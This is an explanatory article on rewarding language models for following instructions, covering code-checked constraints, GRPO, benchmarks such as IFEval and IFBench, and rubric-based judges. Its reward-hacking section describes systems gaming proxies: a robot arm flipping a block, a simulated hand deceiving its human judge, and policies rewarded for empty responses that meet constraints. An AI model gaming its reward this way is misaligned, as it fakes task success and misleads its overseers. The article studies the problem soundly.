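# Rewarding Language Models for Following Instructions: Code-Checked Constraints and Judged Compliance

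## What it means to reward a model for following instructions

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, a program that generates text, to do what a person asks in ordinary words. Developers build much of this ability through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a short program that tests one stated condition, such as a word count, or from a person or another language model that judges whether the response followed the prompt. In either case, somebody has to decide what counts as compliance, which an ordinary prompt leaves open to interpretation.

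Suppose a parent types "Explain why the sky is blue, in exactly three sentences, using the word scatter", and plans to read the response to a six-year-old. The request is the task, which is to explain why the sky is blue. The constraints are the conditions the prompt states for the response, which are to use exactly three sentences and include the word "scatter". The intent is what the parent wants from the response, most of which the prompt doesn't state. Here, the parent wants a true explanation in words that a six-year-old knows.

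The response "Scatter is a word. It has seven letters. This is the third sentence." meets both constraints but doesn't answer the request. Three sentences on how air molecules scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength would do both, but the child wouldn't understand them. A clear, friendly explanation in four sentences breaks a constraint, and whether that matters depends on why the parent asked for three, which the prompt also doesn't say. The parent may have picked three as a guess at how long the child will sit still, or copied it from a school worksheet.

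Researchers make similar distinctions under different names. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, divide a user's input into a request and its constraints, and count a response as successful only if it gives a substantive answer and meets the constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, write of a task and its output constraints. Intent is harder to define. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, distinguish explicit intentions, such as having an instruction followed, from implicit ones, such as getting a truthful answer. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, separate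 a user's immediate desires (for the parent, three sentences about the sky) from the final goals behind them (a child who understands), and both from background standards that a response should meet even if nobody states them.

### Policy, reward and drift

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it amounts to a rule for acting: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward is a number attached to a finished response. At this stage nobody shows the policy a correct answer. It produces responses by sampling from its own probabilities, the rewards come back, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. (Pyatkin and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.)

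The reward doesn't indicate which features of a response earned it. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the sky prompt, the reward covers only the prompt's two constraints, and three of the responses meet both. Training makes those three more probable, along with anything else they have in common, so if they are also curt, the policy becomes a little more curt.

Developers usually begin with a model that already writes well, and they want to keep that. So they subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training then maximises the average of

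reward − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to that response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the price of drift. With a high β the policy stays close to where it began. With β at zero there is no penalty at all, a setting that Pyatkin and colleagues chose for some of their runs.

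*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy can otherwise drift into low-quality or unnatural language that happens to score highly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes over-optimization in related terms, as a model learning so much from one reward that it gets worse at things the reward did not cover. The penalty is a blunt way to limit this, because it is the same whether a change of a given size makes the explanation of the sky better or worse.

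### From human preferences to code

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) points out that this differs from performing the task a user wants. The text that follows a question isn't always an answer. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with similar prompts about gravity, relativity and the big bang.

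Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training target to responses that people prefer. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write good responses and then rank four to nine of the model's responses to a prompt. They trained a second network, the reward model, on these rankings. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which served as the reward. The difference between two responses' numbers represents the logarithm of the odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

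Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers to infer what the user wanted, to weigh truthfulness and possible harm, and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. OpenAI said it relied on people because the problems were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them. A reward based on their judgments could, in principle, track the request, the constraints and the intent together. But the labelers had not written the prompts. A labeler would have seen the parent's sentence but not the child, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading could differ from what the user meant.

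InstructGPT still had trouble with stated constraints. It did worse when an instruction contained several of them, or when it asked for something that is hard for language models, such as a summary in a set number of sentences. Labelers evaluating the models also marked, yes or no, whether a response satisfied the constraint in its instruction. When the constraint was a sentence count, a few lines of code could have checked it.

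Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a benchmark that checks with code whether a model followed instructions. They objected that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that using a model as the evaluator gives misleading results when the model judges poorly. They also noted that some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", have no clear standard. IFEval leaves these out, so it doesn't test tone or suitability for a child. Its 541 prompts are built around 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as sentence limits and required keywords.

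IFEval was used only to evaluate finished models. A year later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of check as a reward in training *Tülu 3*, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the usual objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns pass or fail. They called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were ordinary instructions with IFEval-style constraints attached.

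A response received a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 if it failed. For the smallest model, β, the weight on the penalty, was 0.05. If training had doubled the probability of each of the 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, the penalty would have been about 2, so a passing response would still have had a net reward of about 8. Lambert and colleagues ran this stage last, after training on demonstrations and on preferences. Pyatkin and colleagues then widened the range of constraints and named the approach IF-RLVR.

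The field first based rewards on people's overall preferences because automatic metrics missed too much. Within three years, it was using an automatic metric as the reward for these prompts. Developers can now use both kinds of reward in the same training pipeline.

### Reward hacking

Both signals are proxies, meaning that they stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in training. Early on, a higher proxy reward tends to go with better work. Stronger optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual responses, for which a higher reward may no longer go with better work.

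Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It is older than language models. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases of the broader behaviour in its title, in which a system meets the literal specification of an objective but misses the intended outcome. Two of the cases correspond to the two signals, code checks and judged compliance. In the first, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and wrote code that rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In the second, the reward came from human feedback on a grasping task, and the simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the person judging to be holding it.

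More formal definitions differ over how bad the outcome has to be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, across the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose at random, as language models do), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant reward. This set includes many policies that a given training run would never reach, so the result rules out a general guarantee against hacking but doesn't show how often hacking happens in practice.

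Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation where the true goal is to cut total commuting time, for example, the base policy is typical human driving. This definition is easier to apply to language models, since developers can compare a model before and after training, but they have to decide what the true reward is. Suppose the starting model explains the sky beautifully in four sentences and the trained model explains it passably in three. Training helped if the parent needed exactly three sentences, but if three was a guess, the parent is worse off even though measured compliance went up. Whether training helped depends on how much the constraint mattered to the person who wrote it, which neither code nor a judge can determine from the prompt.

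### What each signal can miss

A checker takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same result for the same response. It can count sentences or search for "scatter" in thousands of responses. But it tests only what its author wrote into it, so the response about the seven-letter word passes. Because the checker is consistent, a policy that exploits a gap in it during training collects the reward every time. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints people really use are hard to check with code, and that those that are easy to check can look contrived.

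A judge can consider in one reading whether the explanation is right, whether a child would follow it and whether it is three sentences long. Some judges use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for the specific prompt. Human judgment is expensive and unreliable. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once to save money. A language model costs less than a human judge, but Wang and colleagues warn that the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots and biases.

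Accuracy alone is not enough to rank code checkers and judges. A good checker will count sentences more accurately than nearly any judge, but it cannot assess whether the child would understand. Wang and colleagues observe that people often take programmatic rewards to be robust against hacking because the verdict is objective. But when an objective check covers only a narrow requirement, everything outside that requirement still goes unrewarded.

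This leaves three risks to test. Literal compliance means satisfying the wording of an instruction while missing its purpose, as the seven-letter response does. Neglect of unstated intent is subtler, because a response can do a fair job of everything the prompt mentions and still fail the user, as the inverse fourth power does when read aloud at bedtime. These two risks are hard to separate clearly, and a judge who sees only the prompt may catch only literal compliance.

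Over-compliance is carrying out an instruction that the model should have refused, questioned or limited. If the parent had instead asked for a threatening letter to a neighbour, a letter with three sentences and a required word would still pass the checker. A judge could give the letter a lower score, but only if the developer wants that. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with avoiding harm, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training. They wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they mostly followed instructions even where this could lead to harm in the real world. OpenAI said at the time that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, and that fixing this requires models to refuse certain instructions. A reward for compliance would then have to score some refusals above the response the user asked for.

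## How code checks a constraint and turns it into a reward

In IF-RLVR, a program builds each training prompt by appending constraints to a request from an existing collection of prompts. The constraints come from a list of instruction templates with blanks, such as "Answer with at most {N} sentences". The program fills in the blanks and stores the values. The policy then writes several responses, and a checker for each constraint tests every response against the stored values. The results for each response add up to its reward.

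### Putting a prompt together

Pyatkin and colleagues randomly sampled requests from the demonstration data for Tülu 3 and appended up to six constraints to each. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts.

Selecting constraints at random produces some impossible combinations, such as a response entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore kept a dictionary of templates that conflict. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which tests models on IFEval-style prompts, also avoids asking for both a fixed ending and quotation marks around the whole response, presumably because the closing quotation mark would have to come after the ending.

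Other conflicts depend on the numbers in the blanks. Zhou and colleagues mention a prompt that asks for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used a program to check for both arithmetic clashes like this one and forbidden pairs. Among random sets drawn from 36 templates, the program rejected about 32% of those with four constraints, 61% of those with six and 98% of those with twelve.

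To build IFEval, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove the illogical results and rephrase the rest to vary the wording, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. About 56% of IFEval's prompts carry one constraint, 33% carry two and 11% carry three. Editing 100,000 training prompts by hand would be difficult. A dictionary of conflicts also compares constraints only with one another, not with the request, so a training prompt can still ask for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice.

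### What a checker does

Each template has its own short function. Here are three in the style of IFEval, in pseudocode:

```
sentence_count(response, n):
    pieces = cut response after each ".", "!" or "?"
             that comes before a space or line break
    return (number of pieces == n)

keyword(response, word, n):
    hits = number of places where word occurs, ignoring capitals
    return (hits >= n)

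ending(response, phrase):
    return (response ends with phrase, ignoring trailing spaces)
```

The sky prompt needs the first with n = 3 and the second with the word "scatter" and n = 1. Small choices in the code determine what the constraint means. As written, `keyword` accepts "scattered" because it contains "scatter". One more line of code could require the exact word, and a response saying "the air scatters blue light" would then fail. The parent would probably be happy with either check.

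None of the three functions receives the request, which is how the response about the seven-letter word can pass.

Even simple functions reject some responses that a person would accept. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that last sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown, a plain-text formatting convention, break the match. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score runs it on eight versions of the response and counts a pass if any version passes:

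followed_loose(response, constraint) = true if followed(t(response), constraint) is true for any of the eight edits t

The eight edits are every combination, including none, of three changes: deleting the asterisks, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. If the response to the sky prompt opens with "Happy to help!" on its own line and continues with three sentences, the strict checker counts four sentences and fails it. The loose checker drops the first line and passes it. But the loose checker also passes a response with four real sentences if the last one is on its own line, so Zhou and colleagues offer it only as a complement to the strict score. In 2023, the two scores were close for GPT-4, which met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

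### From checks to an update

Pyatkin and colleagues calculate the reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints as

reward = Σ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n

where vᵢ is the result of the i-th checker, and the multiplier mᵢ and the weight wᵢ let a developer make some constraints count for more than others. If a pass is worth 1, a fail 0, every multiplier 1 and every weight 1/n, the reward is simply the fraction of constraints that the response meets.

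GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns these rewards into an update. Pyatkin and colleagues credit it to a 2024 paper on the mathematics model DeepSeekMath. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt (Pyatkin and colleagues used 16), and the algorithm gives each response an advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

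A positive advantage makes every token of that response more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the sky prompt, and the reward is the fraction of the two constraints met.

| Response | Three sentences? | "Scatter"? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a good explanation in three sentences | yes | yes | 1 | 0.90 |
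| B: a good explanation in four sentences | no | yes | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| C: "Scatter. Scatter. Scatter." | yes | yes | 1 | 0.90 |
| D: an off-topic reply | no | no | 0 | −1.51 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.415, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.625) / 0.415, or about 0.90. C has the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces C, the empty answer, as strongly as A, the good one, and pushes the policy away from B, which the parent would much rather read aloud than C. This happens even though both checkers worked correctly. Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models put constraints ahead of the request, which somewhat lowered response quality, and they tried adding a reward model to counter this.

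B's penalty depends on the other responses in its group. If the policy improves and replaces D with another response that meets both constraints, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, and B's advantage falls from −0.30 to −1.73, although B is still the same good explanation with the same extra sentence. That is a larger penalty than the off-topic reply received in the first group. If all four responses pass, they all have an advantage of zero, so the checkers neither favour A over C nor steer the policy away from C.

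An all-or-nothing reward, like the one Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3, would give the original four responses 1, 0, 1 and 0. B and D would both have an advantage of −1, so the update would penalize a good answer with one sentence too many as much as an off-topic reply. Partial credit matters more as the number of constraints grows. When Vasileva gave 15 models prompts with eight constraints, the models met an individual constraint about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward, many groups would contain no passing response, and the policy learns little from a group whose rewards are all the same.

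GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces sometimes. To test whether these included correct ones, *VerIF* (2025) sampled up to 64 responses to each IFEval prompt from two models trained on demonstrations. The share of prompts with at least one fully correct response among the 64 was more than 20% higher than the share the models got right in a single try, so the models could already produce correct responses for GRPO to reinforce, though not reliably.

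### Do models learn the skill or the list?

By 2025, models as small as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Anyone could train on its 25 templates, and Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned those templates rather than a general ability to follow constraints. To test this, they wrote 58 new constraints for a benchmark called IFBench and 29 more for training, called IFTrain.

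Some of the new constraints in IFBench came from people who use language models, and others were written to cover skills such as counting and copying. The benchmark includes only constraints that a Python function can easily check. For example, a response may have to contain two declarative sentences for every question, nest brackets five deep, or start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Most of the 300 prompts attach these constraints to requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. People checked every pairing of request and constraint. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

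The training and test constraints overlap more than the design intends. Both IFTrain, the training list, and IFBench, the test list, include the instruction to place a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence. Both also include a palindrome constraint, which requires one palindrome in IFTrain and ten in IFBench. Most IFBench constraints have no such close match in IFTrain, but some of the improvement on IFBench probably comes from practice on nearly the same task.

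In the main result, IF-RLVR raised Tülu-3-8B-DPO's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. This eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 had learned from demonstrations and preferences but not yet from checkers. These figures come from the result tables of Pyatkin and colleagues. Their introduction gives a rise from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, but in the tables 28.9 is the score of the finished Tülu 3 model, which had already trained with checkers, and 45.9 is the score of a Qwen model. The IFBench gains varied by type of constraint, with scores rising from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, and from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting.

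Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different model in *LIFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with GRPO, and its score rose from 27.0 to 43.0 on IFBench and from 71.2 to 76.4 on IFEval. Its scores fell slightly on two benchmarks that include requirements about content and use a judge for at least part of the scoring, from 39.2 to 37.4 on AdvancedIF and from 32.4 to 31.6 on ComplexBench. So what the model learned carried over to unfamiliar constraints that code can check, but not to instruction following more broadly.

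#### What helps a model generalise

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data to see what drove the improvement. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have no more than three constraints and IFBench's no more than two.

They also mixed the 29 training constraints with varying numbers of IFEval templates, from five to all 25. The full mixture did best on IFEval, as expected, since it contains the test's own templates. IFBench scores changed much less.

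Another experiment varied the numbers in the blanks. For "at most N sentences", for example, one model was trained on values between 20 and 40 and then tested on values between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as that model and often better. A policy that had learned to count sentences in general would have handled either range, so at least part of what these models learned was tied to particular lengths.

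IFEval scores dropped most when training left out all length constraints or all keyword constraints. Leaving out changes of case, such as writing everything in capitals, or detectable formats, such as bullet points, made hardly any difference. Before this training, Tülu-3-8B-DPO already scored 94.2 on detectable formats but only 68.6 on length, so it had less to learn from the categories whose removal made little difference.

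#### GRPO against DPO

Checkers can also supply data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses that developers prepare in advance. Training makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models respond to prompts with up to five constraints. They paired responses that met every constraint with responses that missed at least one, and ran both algorithms on the same 31,751 prompts.

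| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, demonstrations only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, demonstrations and preferences | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison. The margin is large on IFEval, where DPO left the stronger starting model slightly worse than before. On IFBench, the margin for that model is only 1.3 points, or about four prompts out of 300, which could easily be chance. DPO also learned from other models' responses, whereas GRPO scored the policy's own, so some of GRPO's advantage may come from the source of the responses rather than the algorithm.

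The pairs were hard to collect because the five models met all the constraints in only 6% to 26% of their responses, and 54% of the fully correct cases had just one constraint. GRPO can learn without a perfect response, because partial credit gives a higher reward for meeting three constraints than for meeting two.

#### Starting from a base model

A base model, like the original GPT-3, has had no training in following instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues ran IF-RLVR on three base models and on three models that had already had such training. These are the scores afterwards:

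| Family | Base start: IFEval | Base start: IFBench | Instruction-tuned start: IFEval | Instruction-tuned start: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned version: Tülu-3-8B-DPO) | 88.2 | 54.1 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 53.7 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 46.6 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

The tuned models finished ahead of the base models on the familiar constraints and behind them on the new ones. But the base models trained with a template that asked them to reason before answering, and they had up to 10,240 tokens to do it, against 2,048 in the standard setup, so the result doesn't show that instruction tuning harms generalisation. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base models' better IFBench scores to the reasoning. That seems plausible, since drafting a sentence and counting its words before answering should help a model meet constraints like these.

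They also tried conversations in which a later message adds the constraint by asking the model to rewrite an earlier response. Training only on these conversations lowered the tuned Qwen model's IFBench score on ordinary single prompts to 34.7, compared with 45.9 after training on single prompts. Training on a mixture of the two raised it to 54.8.

#### Scores in 2026

IFBench soon became easier for leading models. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%. The firm averages five runs over 294 prompts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

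In May 2026 Ai2, where most of IFBench's creators work, wrote that IFBench had not saturated. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its general index of model intelligence because it no longer separated the leading models well enough.

The IFBench scores that Ai2 published in May did not follow general ability closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of those Claude models, Opus 4.7, was near the top of the general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that this kind of instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding or tool use. If so, a high IFBench score partly reflects training for constraints like these, as Pyatkin and colleagues had suspected of high IFEval scores.

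### Where checkers go wrong

A checker can misjudge the constraint it tests. Vasileva examined 55,962 failures recorded with an earlier, 30-constraint version of the benchmark and found that 5,733 (10.2%) were errors of the checker or the prompt. Nearly two-thirds of these errors occurred because the model added a note about following the constraint. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter j, as instructed, and then add a note saying that it had avoided the letter j. Such notes explained 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the constraint to avoid a letter.

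Formatting caused many of the others. A checker that looked for the first letter of a heading found the Markdown "#" instead. Sentence splitting failed on numbered lists because the full stop in "1." looked like the end of a sentence. The function `sentence_count` above has the same flaw, and it would also count an extra sentence if a response mentioned "Mr. Sun". Word counts also depend on where the code splits the text. "Sky-blue" counts as one word if the function splits at spaces and two if it splits at punctuation.

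In a benchmark, errors like these lower a score by a few points, but in training they change the policy's behavior. A policy that loses reward each time it uses a numbered list under a sentence limit will learn to stop using numbered lists there, even when a list would help the reader. The opposite error, in which a checker passes a response that breaks the constraint, is more worrying for training, but Vasileva's audit covered only recorded failures and so gives no rate for it.

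Developers who want more constraints than they can code by hand may have a language model write the checkers, but this introduces mistakes. *CCTU* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, found a generated check for Markdown formatting that required a heading, a list and emphasised text, when any one of them should have been enough. Another check, meant only to test for JSON, also counted words. Human annotators corrected both. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) is more cautious. Its prompt tells the model to write code only if it is completely sure that the code will test the requirement exactly, and otherwise to return "NONE", which leaves the requirement to a judge.

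Contradictory constraints that get through the filters cause a different problem. Vasileva deliberately wrote 444 impossible prompts, some of which ban the letter e and also require the word "telephone". If such a pair reached an IF-RLVR run with equal weights, no response could earn more than half the reward. A reply that pointed out the contradiction would have to mention "telephone", so it would pass the keyword check and earn the same half as a reply that used the word and ignored the contradiction. The reward would therefore not train the policy to point out the contradiction.

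### How much of what people ask for can code check?

The best evidence about real users' constraints comes from *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 24,731 different constraints from 7,523 tasks that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. *WildIFEval* sorted the constraints into eight types. The most common were to include or avoid certain content, or to emphasise a topic. The others concerned length, format, style, quality, editing an existing text, or playing a role.

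These types don't show what share of constraints code can check. Code can nearly always check length and can often check format. It can also check "include the word scatter," but not "include a comparison a child would know," which belongs to the same type. Lior and colleagues used a model to judge constraints of every type. They also kept only the tenth of tasks that a model had classified most confidently as containing constraints, so their data represent clearly stated constraints.

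In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of models that develop ideas over several turns of conversation, 104 of the 234 firm constraints (44.4%) contained a number that code could test, such as a budget or a maximum duration. The constraints come from the study's own tasks, so the share among ordinary users' constraints may be very different. Code and a judge did not always agree on these numerical constraints. Across 2,981 comparisons, code flagged 0.5% as violations, while the judge marked 3.9% as stretched or violated.

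Training sets have their own mix of constraints, which depends on what is easy to generate and check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counted 8,887 code-checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts from one such set. About 31% required a given phrase, 22% set a number of paragraphs and 18% fixed the opening words. Only 7% set a word count and 2% a sentence count. The 14 models that Lior and colleagues tested on real users' tasks had the most trouble with length constraints. They did better with constraints on what to emphasise, which code can't check.

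## How a judge scores compliance

A short program cannot check whether a response emphasises safety or suits a six-year-old, so a developer who wants to reward these qualities needs a judge. The judge is usually a language model because people are too slow. A training run with 60,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, roughly the scale of IF-RLVR, would need almost a million judgments.

### Preferences, scores and rubrics

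OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT is one form of judge, but OpenAI trained it on comparisons that record only which response a labeler preferred. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these comparisons combine every criterion into one choice. If the limit is three sentences and a labeler prefers a four-sentence explanation of the sky to a three-sentence one, the data don't show whether the labeler overlooked the limit or thought the better explanation was worth an extra sentence.

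Reward models are poor at telling which of several responses followed an instruction most closely. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,011 responses. People marked which constraints each response met, except where a script could do it. The researchers asked 22 judges to rank the responses to each prompt. All the responses to a given prompt came from the same model, so the judges could rely little on differences in style. The rankings were scored by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. People scored 0.755, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, and no dedicated reward model scored above 0.2.

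A developer can instead ask a general-purpose language model for a single score, or give it a rubric and ask about each criterion separately. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared these methods by using each to choose the better response in pairs for DPO. The single score was the average of 25 ratings between 0 and 100, because one rating is noisy. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the tests included InFoBench, a benchmark of more open-ended constraints.

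| Source of the reward | IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Single score from a judge | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The checklist was the only source here that did not lower the IFEval score, though it barely raised it. Some of its items also had a code check, which probably helped on IFEval. On InFoBench, the better reward model came within a point of the checklist. The single score did worst overall, although the same judging model produced the checklist scores.

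### From verdicts to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get one number from a rubric. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and their weights and returns a single score. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts, usually as a weighted average:

reward = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n

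Here vᵢ is the judge's verdict on criterion i (1 or 0), and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The all-or-nothing version multiplies the verdicts:

reward = v₁ · v₂ · … · vₙ

This is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

A rubric for the sky prompt might have three criteria: a correct explanation, exactly three sentences, and the word "scatter". With equal weights, "Scatter. Scatter. Scatter." scores 2/3, and so does a correct explanation that uses the word but runs to four sentences. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation: a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. If the explanation has a weight of 3 and the other criteria 1 each, the four-sentence explanation scores 0.8 and the repeated word 0.4. The all-or-nothing version gives both responses 0.

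Rubrics can also list faults, such as claiming that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, and give them negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts the weight of each fault and raises any negative total to 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that gives credit for each fault avoided, so even a blank reply earns some credit. Under GRPO, only a response's score relative to its group matters, so the two formulas produce the same advantages unless a total under the first formula falls below 0. The first formula then gives a harmful response the same score as a blank one.

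Some developers replace the yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which are much like yes-or-no verdicts.

### RIFL, from expert rubrics to a trained model

Meta's RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning) uses the all-or-nothing reward. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the RIFL pipeline and the benchmark the paper is named after. Experts working through a data vendor wrote the benchmark's 1,645 prompts and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. Some prompts are single messages with six or more instructions. Others are conversations in which instructions from earlier turns or a system prompt still apply. The person who wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric, an advantage over InstructGPT's labelers, who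 had to infer what someone else had meant.

Writing rubrics by hand for a large training set is impractical, so He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, on thousands of expert rubrics to write them. To test it on new prompts, they had a language model match its criteria against the experts' and then calculated an F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of Maverick's criteria that an expert had also written) with recall (the share of the expert's criteria that Maverick had also written). Training raised the score from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, Maverick would still miss about a fifth of the experts' criteria, and about a fifth of its own criteria would not match any of theirs.

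The judge is another copy of Llama 4 Maverick. For each criterion, experts recorded whether a response met it and why. The model first learned to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which its verdict matched the expert's. This reward is itself verifiable, since it is checked against the expert's verdicts. On held-out evaluations, the judge's F1 agreement with experts rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test.

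One of the judge's training examples is about hikes in the Ozarks. The user wants a list from earlier in the conversation revised, and the expert's rubric has seven criteria.

| Criterion | Could code check it? | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | The number, but not the location | Yes |
| A header for each section with the trail's name in bold, italics and underline | The formatting, but not whether the name is a trail's | No (bold only) |
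| One to three brief paragraphs describing the hike after each header | The number of paragraphs, but not what they describe | Yes |
| Hikes in order of average time, shortest first | Yes, going by the times in the response | Yes |
| The time at the end of each section | Yes | Yes |
| Times in the form "Xhrs Xmins" | Yes | Yes |
| Two trails from the earlier list replaced with different ones | Mostly, by searching for the old names | Yes |

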